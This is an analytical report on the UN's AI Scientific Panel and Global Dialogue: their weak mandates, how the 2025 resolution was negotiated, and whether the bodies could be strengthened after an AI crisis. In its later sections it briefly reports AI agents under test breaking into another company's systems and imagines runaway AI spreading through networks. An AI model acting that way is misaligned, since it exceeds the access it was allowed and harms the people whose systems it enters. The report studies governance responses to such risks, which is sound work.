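# The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI as Institutions That Could Be Strengthened After an AI Crisis

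## What did the United Nations create in August 2025?

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) in a single resolution on 26 August 2025. The Panel consists of 40 experts who assess research on AI for governments and report once a year. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of at most two days at which governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Neither body can make rules, inspect laboratories or compel anyone to do anything. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel states that it will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and describes the Dialogue similarly.

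These bodies are weak, but they could matter after a grave AI accident or attack. Governments may then accept controls that they refuse today, and strengthening a body that already has members, a mandate and some staff could be quicker than building a new one. How useful that would be depends on exactly what the UN created and what states removed during negotiations.

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which debates, makes recommendations, approves the UN's budget and can create new bodies under its own authority. Its resolutions on a subject like AI carry political weight but do not legally bind states. The Security Council has 15 members, and five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats and can veto its decisions. The Council can impose legal obligations on every member state when it finds a threat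 to international peace. The Council had no part in creating the Panel or the Dialogue, so no state or company is obliged to give either of them information or access, or to obey them.

### From an advisory group to a resolution

The idea came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Its final report, in 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue. Member states agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. They left the design of the two bodies to later talks.

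The President of the Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to run those talks. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists a first consultation on 17 January 2025, a first full draft (the "zero draft") on 19 March, five readings of it, and then four revisions between 15 May and 17 July. When the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent all delegations the fourth revision, they said the negotiations had reached their final stage. They put the text under a silence procedure until one o'clock the next afternoon, meaning it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected before then. The text that the Assembly adopted almost six weeks later differed from this draft on some of the most contested points.

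Much of the difficulty came from disagreement between states that wanted governments in charge and states that wanted the scientists to work independently. In June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary from a civil society organisation that lobbied on the text, reported that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, could not support the draft as it stood. By August the bloc supported the text. In its statement at the adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) said it had pressed for help with building AI capacity, a say in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and continuity under "a strong intergovernmental framework".

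The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means only that no state asked for one. Several governments stated reservations immediately afterwards. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic, unofficial transcript of the meeting, Argentina dissociated itself from the whole text. The European Union was "not entirely satisfied" but joined the consensus. The United States dissociated itself from the passages on gender and on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and said it regarded the Panel as a "non-binding" scientific process.

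### What the Panel may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, gives the Panel 40 members who serve for three years "in their personal capacity", not as delegates of a government or an employer. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates and members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. The resolution does not assign anyone to review these disclosures or set any consequence for a declared conflict.

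The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

Their task is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. That wording does not provide for the Panel to run its own tests of a model or investigate an accident. Its main product is one annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can set out the evidence that bears on a policy choice, but it should not tell governments what to choose. It may also publish thematic briefs, short reports on a single question, "as it deems necessary". These are the most flexible part of the mandate because the resolution fixes neither their subjects nor their dates. The co-chairs can also brief the full Assembly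 up to twice a year and hear its views.

### What the Dialogue may do, and who pays

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside a larger UN event. The Assembly scheduled the 2026 meeting alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the 2027 meeting alongside a forum on science and technology in New York. The programme consists of a plenary meeting with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. The list of subjects starts with safe and trustworthy AI systems, followed by the gaps in capacity between rich and poor countries, human rights, human oversight, the compatibility of national rules, and open-source models.

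Each session of the Dialogue ends with a summary written by two co-chairs, whom the President of the Assembly appoints for that session. Governments do not negotiate or sign it. The resolution makes one modest exception by requiring the co-chairs of the 2027 session to also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

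Both bodies have little money. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find staff support for them "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which donors must disclose publicly. Just before the adoption, a Secretariat official gave the only cost estimates then available, which were $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. These excluded travel, which the Secretariat expected donors to cover, and the meetings themselves, whose cost it could not yet estimate. The official added that the UN's ability to carry out the mandate would depend on having enough cash. The United Kingdom, which supported the Panel, complained in the same meeting that member states were deciding without full clarity on the cost.

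### What changed between the drafts

Comparing drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* with the final text shows where states disagreed. The second revision (4 June), third revision (24 June) and fourth revision (17 July) cover the last weeks of bargaining.

| Provision | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | Adopted, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
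| Military AI | Preamble mentions that the Compact covers the "non-military domain" | Resolution "does not touch" military development or use | Limit extends to the activities of both bodies | As on 17 July |
| Conflicts of interest | Assembly "encourages" disclosure | Assembly "requires" disclosure | As on 24 June | As on 24 June |
| Panel's updates to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
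| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Text on AI governance for governments to agree | A chapter in the high-level review | A separate Assembly resolution before the review | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Future of both bodies | Both "shall be reviewed" in the high-level review | Assembly "may" decide on their continuation | As on 24 June | As on 24 June |

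The military exclusion became stricter during the negotiations. In early June the phrase "non-military" only described the Compact. By mid-July it restricted what the Panel and the Dialogue themselves could do, and the Assembly kept that wording. After the adoption, Russia stressed that the activities of both bodies should be "strictly limited" to civilian matters, since other UN forums already deal with autonomous weapons. Global Partners Digital had objected to the June wording because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. The objection is strong, since the resolution does not define military AI, and a model that helps a criminal break into a power grid would presumably help an army do the same. A cautious Panel could read the limit as a reason to avoid the very cases that alarm governments most, although the exclusion is in the preamble and could be read more narrowly.

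By contrast, disclosing conflicts of interest changed from a request to a duty, though the new wording dropped the June text's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, which made the definition slightly looser. The Panel also regained the right to form working groups, which the 4 June text had left out.

The provision on a text for governments to agree on changed more than any other. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a bulletin from a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups, describes a May draft that provided for a declaration on AI governance, to be adopted by the Assembly. The June and July drafts moved from a chapter to a resolution and then to a declaration. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) records that the idea of a resolution proved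 contentious. It identifies the replacement of negotiations on a declaration with consultations on common understandings as the most significant change between the July draft and the final text. A declaration would have been no more binding than common understandings, but governments would have had to negotiate its wording, and a later crisis meeting could have started from an agreed text. The United States objected even to the weaker version, telling the Assembly that no such agreement was necessary.

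Some of the larger losses came before June. The first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) of 28 February, would have had the Panel scan the horizon and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". The zero draft in March, as quoted in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a set of recommendations for improving it, still included assessments of AI's capabilities through "timely and adaptive outputs". None of this wording is in the resolution, yet the UN's FAQ describes the Panel as an "early-warning system". The Panel's thematic briefs could serve that purpose, but only if its members chose to use them that way, because the mandate no longer calls for early warnings.

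The May draft also contained a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the Assembly in which governments would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work, give it input and help choose the committee that appointed its members. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) shows that both the plenary and the appointment committee had been removed by 4 June. When the resolution was adopted, Iran said it regretted the lack of such a plenary. A plenary would have given governments a regular place to act on the Panel's findings, but also to pressure the Panel, so its removal did not clearly weaken the Panel. Global Partners Digital, which cared most about outside participation, called the 4 June draft a "clear regression" because removing the committee left the choice of members to the Secretary-General and the Assembly.

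### From paper to working bodies

The Assembly launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, and the UN opened the call for Panel members the same day. By the end of October, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied. The Assembly appointed the 40 people on Guterres's list in February 2026, after the United States insisted on a recorded vote. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The members are 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regional groups.

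The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its staff work under the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with people from the ITU and from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) shows that the March 2025 text named these three organisations before negotiators removed the names. The UN says that the staff do not direct the Panel's scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN approval, but the resolution does not include either provision.

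In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa described the Panel as 40 scientists from 37 countries who included only findings with broad scientific consensus. The Panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the date set for the first full Dialogue in Geneva.

States agreed in the Compact that a panel should exist, but the Panel first met more than seventeen months after the Compact was adopted. Governments frightened by a disaster might move faster, but seventeen months is a reasonable estimate of the time that a body already at work could save them. That advantage may not last, because the Assembly can decide the future of both the Panel and the Dialogue during the high-level review, which falls in a session that opens about seventeen months before the first Panel members' terms end.

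## What does it mean to treat weak bodies as preparation for a crisis?

One argument treats the Panel and the Dialogue as preparation for an AI crisis. It holds that governments will not agree today to an international body that can inspect AI companies or enforce rules on them, but that a grave AI accident or attack would change what they will accept for a while. With little time to act, they would turn to bodies that already exist. A weak body that they had set up beforehand would therefore save time, perhaps months, and its members, habits and texts would influence what governments agreed to.

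In this argument, an AI shock is an AI-related event serious or visible enough to quickly change what governments will agree to. A standing body exists between crises and has members, a mandate and some staff. It is latent crisis infrastructure if its main value is that governments could quickly give it stronger powers after a shock.

No one appears to have published the whole argument about the Panel and the Dialogue specifically. This report reconstructs the four steps from political science and from remarks by people who write about the UN and AI, several of whom come close to one step. Carnegie Endowment (2024), in advice on international scientific assessments of AI risk, warned that any new process takes time to win support and suggested that the existing UK-led assessment might have to continue until others were ready. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific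 Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes technical consensus as a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on AI harms. Time and consensus would both be scarce in a crisis, which is the reason to build support and consensus beforehand.

Others dislike planning around a disaster at all. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an opinion piece from the National University of Singapore, argues that voluntary commitments by AI companies cannot replace public authority. That view is compatible with the crisis argument, since someone can want binding rules now and also want governments to be ready in case they refuse to make any until something goes wrong.

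### What the UN's own advisers said about a stronger agency

The closest thing to an official version of the argument is *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the United Nations advisory body that first proposed the Panel and the Dialogue. The body's terms of reference asked for recommendations on a new international agency for AI. After consulting widely, it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It proposed lighter arrangements that governments could realistically set up within a year.

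They expected this judgment to change if the danger grew. Should the risks of AI become "more serious, and more concentrated", they wrote, states might need an institution with all the powers that they were declining to recommend. They suggested several signs that could justify opening formal talks:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state
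- indications of "superintelligence", which they said the AI systems of 2024 did not show.

The resulting agency might set safety standards, monitor AI systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations, and coordinate emergency responses.

The advisers thought both bodies could help bring about such an agency. The Panel could commission research on when one would become necessary, and governments could let it evolve as AI's capabilities outgrew known safeguards. The Dialogue might in time become a place where governments share information about AI incidents, as they do about disease outbreaks through the World Health Organization (WHO). The advisers also noted that safety standards, once formalised, could give a future agency something to verify.

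This does not fully support the crisis argument. The advisers mostly imagined a new agency alongside the Panel, and said little about turning the Panel into one. They also thought a crisis was a bad time to start. Because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, they wrote, waiting for a threat to emerge "may mean that any response will come too late". The signs they describe are warnings of danger, so a government that acted on them would be acting before the disaster.

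According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), the Panel later warned similarly, in its preliminary report of 1 July, that the chance to write common rules may not last, at a time when two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. A shock could make governments willing to act only after that chance had gone.

### Three claims of different strength

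The four steps can support a modest claim, a strong one or an extreme one.

The modest claim is that the two bodies would help somewhat after a shock. Evidence for it would be governments asking the Panel for a quick assessment of an incident, or using contacts made at the Dialogue to compare what they know. The claim would be weaker if governments handled several serious incidents entirely elsewhere and ignored the Panel's work. The standard is low, and a single useful brief might meet it.

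Calling the bodies latent crisis infrastructure implies a strong claim, that help in a crisis is the largest benefit they offer. Let *p* be the chance that a shock happens while the bodies exist, *q* the chance that governments then choose to strengthen them, and *G* the gain over what governments would have managed without them. The expected benefit in a crisis is *p* × *q* × *G*, and the strong claim is true only if this exceeds the value of everything the bodies do in ordinary years. If, for illustration, a shock is as likely as not and governments would turn to these bodies one time in ten, the gain in the crisis would have to be more than twenty times the value of all their ordinary work. A dramatic story about a disaster therefore isn't enough to support the claim. Evidence for it would have to raise estimates of *q* or *G*, for instance past cases in which governments strengthened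 a weak body after a shock and did so faster than they could have built a new one. Cases in which governments went around the existing body would lower estimates of *q*.

The extreme claim is that the bodies have little value outside a crisis. Annual reports that no ministry uses and Dialogue sessions that change nobody's policy would support it. It would be weaker if a government with few AI experts of its own used the Panel's findings to write a law. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Oweke writes that the Panel could have this kind of everyday value by giving governments a shared body of evidence for making policy. He adds that this depends on whether it can balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

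The extreme claim is also hard to reconcile with the argument meant to justify it. If the Panel produced nothing useful in ordinary years, governments would have no reason to trust it in a crisis. Most of what would make it useful then, such as a record of being right and officials who know its members, comes from its routine work.

### Why a shock might change what governments accept

The second step draws on the political scientist John Kingdon's study of how issues reach the top of the US federal government's agenda. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, summarises his account. Three "streams" run separately most of the time: problems that people want solved, policy ideas that specialists have worked out, and politics, including the public mood and changes of government. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens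 briefly, and a proposal has a much better chance of becoming law.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), reviewing Kingdon's approach, write that most policy windows "close before anyone has the chance to exploit them", often because attention moves to another problem. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, lists Kingdon's reasons for a window closing. The problem may seem to have gone away, the crisis may pass, a key official may leave, or no single alternative may emerge for people to rally behind.

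That last reason is the best argument in Kingdon's work for preparing in advance, but it requires having a proposal ready. Although the Panel exists, no negotiated text sets out which powers governments would give it, so after a shock its supporters would have no plan to offer. Others already have plans. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* calls for a special session of the General Assembly to discuss an observatory that would give early warnings, a certification system for advanced AI, a framework convention and a study of a new UN agency. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues for a treaty. If several such proposals competed with a plan to strengthen the Panel after a shock, governments might fail to settle on any of them before the window closed.

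Kingdon was also describing one country, where a president can raise a problem and a bureaucracy can supply solutions. An agreement at the UN needs support from many countries, each with its own politics. A shock that alarmed the US government but not China's would open a policy window in only one of the two countries whose agreement matters most.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the shocks themselves, which he calls focusing events. These are sudden, relatively rare events that do harm or reveal the risk of it. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most natural disasters and industrial accidents of this kind change the dominant issues on the agenda in their field. They can also prompt interest groups to mobilise. His book *After Disaster* is about why only some earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change policy.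 Birkland (2018) argued that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad, and that policy researchers had adopted only the part that describes a sudden event pushing everything else off the agenda. He says such an event gives people who want a particular change better arguments for it.

Birkland's findings support the second step on attention but less clearly on agreement, because he also found that after an event, groups often try to contain an issue as well as expand it. After an AI disaster, the company responsible and its host government would have strong reasons to describe the disaster as a one-off failure that they had already fixed. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields, so a pattern from oil spills may not carry over to AI. Unlike oil on a beach, which everyone can see, an AI system's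 part in a power cut could take months to establish.

### Why governments might turn to a body that already exists

In *After Hegemony*, the international relations scholar Robert Keohane explains why governments should build institutions before they need them. He writes about international regimes, the sets of rules and procedures through which governments cooperate on a subject such as trade. Governments find it hard to make agreements because bargaining is slow, no authority can enforce the result, and each has to guess whether the others will keep their word. A regime reduces these difficulties by providing meetings, information and a record of who has behaved well. But the same difficulties make the regime itself hard to set up, so regimes are "easier to maintain than they are to create". If building regimes took no effort, Keohane argues, governments could wait until a problem arose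 and make an agreement then.

He concludes that governments should try to modify an unsatisfactory regime, where they can, before abandoning it and starting again. Governments are also more likely to keep an institution they have already paid for, because using it is cheaper than replacing it, even if they would all have preferred a somewhat different design.

This seems to apply less to the Panel and the Dialogue. Keohane was writing about institutions such as the International Monetary Fund, whose dense networks of officials had dealt with one another for decades. The Panel has had members only since February 2026, and both bodies run on small budgets, so governments would lose little by starting again. Maintaining a body is also much easier than giving it power over its members. Keohane warns that governments value their autonomy so highly that institutions with authority over states are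 usually impossible to establish. That supports the first step of the crisis argument, but he describes a lasting preference, which a shock may not remove. He also notes that a severe crisis can itself push governments into creating a new regime, as the 1970s oil crisis did with the International Energy Agency.

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, offer a more exact account of how governments choose. Governments do not compare every possible institution and pick the best. They stop at the first option that is good enough, and consider these options in order:

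1. **Use** the existing institution. A new virus such as SARS, for example, goes to the WHO.
2. **Select** among several existing institutions that could each take the matter.
3. **Change** an institution's basic rules, such as its founding treaty.
4. **Create** a new institution.

After an AI shock, asking the Panel for a thematic brief would count as "use", and taking the matter to the Security Council or the G7 would count as "selection". A new Assembly resolution that let the Panel investigate accidents would be "change", and a treaty setting up an inspectorate would be "creation". The crisis argument depends on governments choosing change and going no further. Jupille and colleagues expect governments to prefer use or selection, and expect any search beyond those to be rare, difficult and slow. They also say that creation is most likely after a systemic breakdown or a major crisis. So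 a modest shock might lead only to another report, while an enormous one might lead governments to build something new. The Panel would gain new powers after a shock between those two sizes, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

The theory also depends on there being an obvious institution to turn to, as the WHO is for disease. AI has several candidates, and the Panel and the Dialogue, both founded in 2025, have had little time to become the default.

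Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013) tested their account on cases of global commerce from the nineteenth century onwards. In the *Conclusion*, they report that existing arrangements had remarkable staying power and that change became possible when those arrangements clearly failed. Governments reached agreement fairly quickly when they could not foresee how severely a new arrangement would affect who won and who lost, but later changes were inevitable and contentious. A frightened Assembly might therefore agree on new powers quickly and then spend years arguing about them.

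### What would already be in place

The fourth step, that a standing body would save time, depends on what governments would find waiting for them. Six things could lie ready.

| What could lie ready | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 40 members with terms until February 2029 | Open to all UN member states and to other stakeholders |
| Procedure | Thematic briefs at any time; up to two updates to the Assembly a year | One scheduled meeting a year |
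| Trusted experts | Experts in place, but governments' trust in them has little history | None of its own |
| Contacts | Members can consult outside experts informally | Ministers, officials and companies meet yearly |
| Draft texts | Reports on evidence, with no draft rules | Co-chairs' summaries; "common understandings" due from 2027 |
| Legal authority | None over states or companies | None over states or companies |

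Most of the time saved in a crisis would come from already having the Panel. The Dialogue's membership would save little time, because the same states belong to the General Assembly and could meet there within days. Choosing 40 experts whom enough governments accept takes much longer, as the talks in 2025 and the appointments in February 2026 showed.

The Panel's procedures are only partly suited to an emergency. United Nations University (2025) argued that technologies like AI need faster reporting than traditional scientific panels provide. In principle, the Panel's thematic briefs allow for this. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* went further, suggesting that reports on urgent questions could be released as preliminary drafts once a working group approved them and finalized after wider consultation. Agreeing on such a rule would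 be tedious in a quiet year, but very hard during a disaster.

The lack of draft texts is the biggest gap that governments could fill without giving anyone new powers. The Next Web's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* points out that the Panel's preliminary report recommends no particular institution or treaty, and that the Geneva Dialogue was meant to begin a process, not to take decisions. Both choices fit the mandates, but they mean that after a shock governments would have experts to consult but no text ready to sign.

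### Could a weak body get in the way of a stronger one?

The displacement objection is that a weak body might make things worse by making a stronger one less likely to be created. If governments stop at the first option that is good enough, the Panel and the Dialogue could become that option. After an AI disaster, leaders could ask the Panel for an urgent report, hold a special session of the Dialogue and tell their voters that the UN was dealing with it. If neither body existed, public pressure might force leaders to choose between building something effective and visibly doing nothing. If the two bodies had this effect, *G* in the formula above would be negative.

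Keohane's sunk costs would make the problem worse, since governments tend to keep institutions they have already invested in. A policy monopoly might do the same. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this concept, from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, as a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has access to decisions about it, which keeps policy stagnant for long periods. The Panel is far from having such control today. But if governments got used to handling AI risk through yearly scientific summaries, they might find it harder to turn to inspectors. States that oppose inspection would have good reason to encourage this, and their praise for the Panel could still be sincere.

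*Bad versus good enough* (2025) examines why decision-makers sometimes create new institutions although an existing one seems suitable and good enough. Its subtitle points to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad experiences more weight than good ones. If governments often behave this way, weak bodies are less of an obstacle than the displacement objection assumes. They are also less useful than the crisis argument assumes, because governments would be quicker to create new ones instead. The crisis argument needs governments to be attached enough to the Panel to start with it and dissatisfied enough to change it.

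An advisory panel may struggle to create the dissatisfaction that makes reform possible. Jupille and colleagues found that change became possible when existing institutions clearly failed at their job, but nobody has given the Panel the job of preventing AI accidents. If an accident happened, the Panel's members could truthfully say that they had described the risk and that governments were responsible for acting on it. An inspectorate that missed the same danger would face demands for reform.

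How much harm weak bodies could do by displacing stronger ones depends on what governments would otherwise have built. The advisory body found little support for a strong agency in 2024, so the two bodies probably displaced nothing better when the Assembly created them. The danger would come after a shock, when something better might be possible. Governments could reduce that danger by agreeing beforehand which kinds of event would oblige them to consider stronger powers, as the advisers' list of warning signs began to do. They could use the high-level review that begins after September 2027 to reach such an agreement, provided they did so before the shock came.

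## What could the Panel and the Dialogue do in a crisis, and who could give them more power?

If an AI crisis happened now, the Panel and the Dialogue would have only the mandates they received in August 2025, because governments have not agreed on which events would require them to consider giving the two bodies more power. The Panel could publish an assessment and brief governments within days or weeks. The Dialogue could do very little before its next annual meeting. The General Assembly could widen both mandates quickly if enough states wanted to, but at the international level only the Security Council or a treaty could require states to make their companies open their records.

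### What each body could do at once

The Panel's most useful tool in an emergency is the thematic brief. No government has to request or approve one, and the UN General Assembly set no minimum time for preparing it. Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That makes them quicker to write but easier to dispute. The Panel issued its first brief in September 2026, about two months after the end of the episode it examined. In that episode, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

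The Panel's right to consult outside experts would let it call a company's engineers or a national AI safety institute on the day of an accident, but they would not have to answer. When the first brief came out, Guterres encouraged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes to engage further, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, but a Secretary-General cannot require them to.

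The Panel can also brief governments. According to an automatic transcript (UN, 2026), the Assembly met informally on 19 June 2026 to hear a briefing on the Panel. Such updates are limited to two a year, which would be restrictive in a fast-moving emergency, but the limit covers only these meetings. The co-chairs could still answer questions from ambassadors, and the Security Council can invite anyone it considers competent to give it information.

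The Panel can also write its own procedures, which could matter more than any of its other freedoms. According to Oweke, governments left this to the Panel because they could not agree on detailed rules, whereas the UN's scientific panels on climate change and biodiversity follow procedures set by plenaries of member states. The AI Panel could therefore adopt an emergency procedure without asking any government. The procedure could settle who may open an urgent assessment, how many members must approve the text, and how the Panel will correct mistakes. This would take less effort than most other preparations, but there is a practical obstacle. Oweke describes 40 experts scattered around the world who meet mostly online and are largely unfamiliar with UN procedure.

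The Dialogue has much less room to respond to a crisis. It next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (The Korea Times, 2026) identifies the co-chairs for that meeting as Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis. They choose its main topics, so if an accident happened in January, they could put it at the top of the May agenda. They cannot convene the Dialogue early, but they could bring governments together sooner through the separate consultations they must hold on "common understandings", for which the Assembly set no dates.

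### What both bodies lack

| Missing power | What exists now | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to company data or models | Published research and voluntary disclosures | Companies by choice, national governments, the Security Council, a treaty |
| A right to receive incident reports | Nothing | National governments, the Security Council, a treaty |
| A duty officer to take alerts at any hour | Staff shared between UN organisations | The Secretary-General, with money from donors or the budget |
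| Power to call states together at short notice | One Dialogue a year | The General Assembly |
| A budget of their own | Existing UN resources and donations | The General Assembly |
| A military remit | A limit to "the non-military domain" | The General Assembly |

The Panel's most serious limitation is its lack of access to information. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and wider research. If the two companies had disclosed nothing, the Panel would have had little to assess. The brief also noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. That is a good reason to collect incident reports in one place, but nobody is required to send them to the Panel.

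The Panel's lack of a duty officer would be much cheaper to fix. An engineer who discovers on a Saturday night that an AI system is spreading through other companies' networks has no emergency number to call at the Panel. A few trained staff working in shifts could run an emergency line.

In the first days of a crisis, nobody may know whether a criminal, a company's runaway software or an army caused the damage. Because of the military limit, the Panel would then have to decide whether to start work without knowing if the event fell within its mandate. It could reasonably begin with the civilian effects and published research on the type of system involved, but a government with something to hide could object even to that.

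Some governments are already interested in a body with powers that neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration on the sidelines of the Assembly. Guterres noted its call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", dpa-AFX reported.

### How states received a general crisis mechanism

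Guterres had already tried to obtain such a convening power for the UN. In *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 report on the future of international cooperation, he proposed an "Emergency Platform" for global crises. In a policy brief in March 2023, he asked the Assembly for standing authority to bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts for a limited period whenever a large enough shock occurred. His list of possible shocks included pandemics, releases of biological agents, large-scale disruption in cyberspace and unforeseen events, and would easily have covered a grave AI accident.

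States did not grant that authority in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. They agreed that complex global shocks call for a more coherent response in which the UN plays a central role, and asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them. During the negotiations, governments had questioned who would decide that a shock had begun and whether the platform would duplicate existing bodies. A proposal to let the Panel's co-chairs summon governments would raise the same questions.

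The timing does not support the argument that a crisis leads states to grant more power either. Guterres made his proposal in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the damage from a badly coordinated response was obvious. By the time states adopted the Pact three years later, the pandemic emergency was over, and they gave him far less than he had asked for. Still, the platform would have covered every kind of shock and let one official decide when to activate it. A power that covered only AI incidents and could be triggered by a set number of states might alarm governments less.

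### Ways to give the bodies more power

The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by resolution and can change them with a new resolution, which any member state can propose. Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority on "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security and decisions on the budget. Other questions need a simple majority. Only votes for and against count, so abstentions lower the number of votes needed. A resolution that gave the Panel a duty officer or asked it for urgent assessments would probably need only a simple majority. Opponents could propose treating it as an important question, which the Assembly would also decide by simple majority.

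Whether a resolution needs a simple or a two-thirds majority could decide whether it passes. On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters, approved a Russian draft on support for the functioning of the Panel and the Dialogue. According to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), 79 states voted for it, 57 voted against and 42 abstained. The draft won 58% of the votes cast, but a two-thirds majority would have required 91 votes in favour, 12 more than it received. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. In February the Assembly had appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, as AP (2026) reported, so support varies greatly with what a text contains and who proposes it.

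A resolution could let the Panel open inquiries, convene states after an incident, or cover military AI, but the Panel could still only request information from companies and governments.

New staff would need money, which the General Assembly approves after its budget committee, the Fifth Committee, has considered the request. All member states sit on the committee, and it prefers to decide by consensus, which gives determined opponents a chance to delay or shrink a request. The Assembly may not vote on a resolution that costs money until the committee has had the chance to report its effect on the budget, and Article 18 of the UN Charter then requires a two-thirds majority for the budget decision. The United States and China together owe about 42% of the UN's regular budget, so a late payment by either would leave less cash even for a request the Assembly had approved. Donations would arrive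 faster, but a Panel that depended on AI companies' money while investigating an AI company would struggle to look impartial.

**An emergency special session.** Resolution 377 (V), which the Assembly adopted in 1950 during the Korean War, covers cases where a veto stops the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to peace. If the Assembly is not already in session, it can then meet within 24 hours at the request of a majority of UN members or any nine Council members, and no Council member can veto the request. The Assembly can recommend collective action but cannot order it. It can also create bodies, as it did at an emergency special session in 2006 when it set up a register of damage caused by Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory.

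This route would save less time than its name suggests, because the Assembly's regular sessions now stay open for most of the year and its President could call an ordinary meeting almost as quickly. The main advantage would be visibility. The route is also an awkward fit for the Panel, since an AI event that plainly threatened international peace would be more likely to involve armed forces and so fall outside the Panel's mandate.

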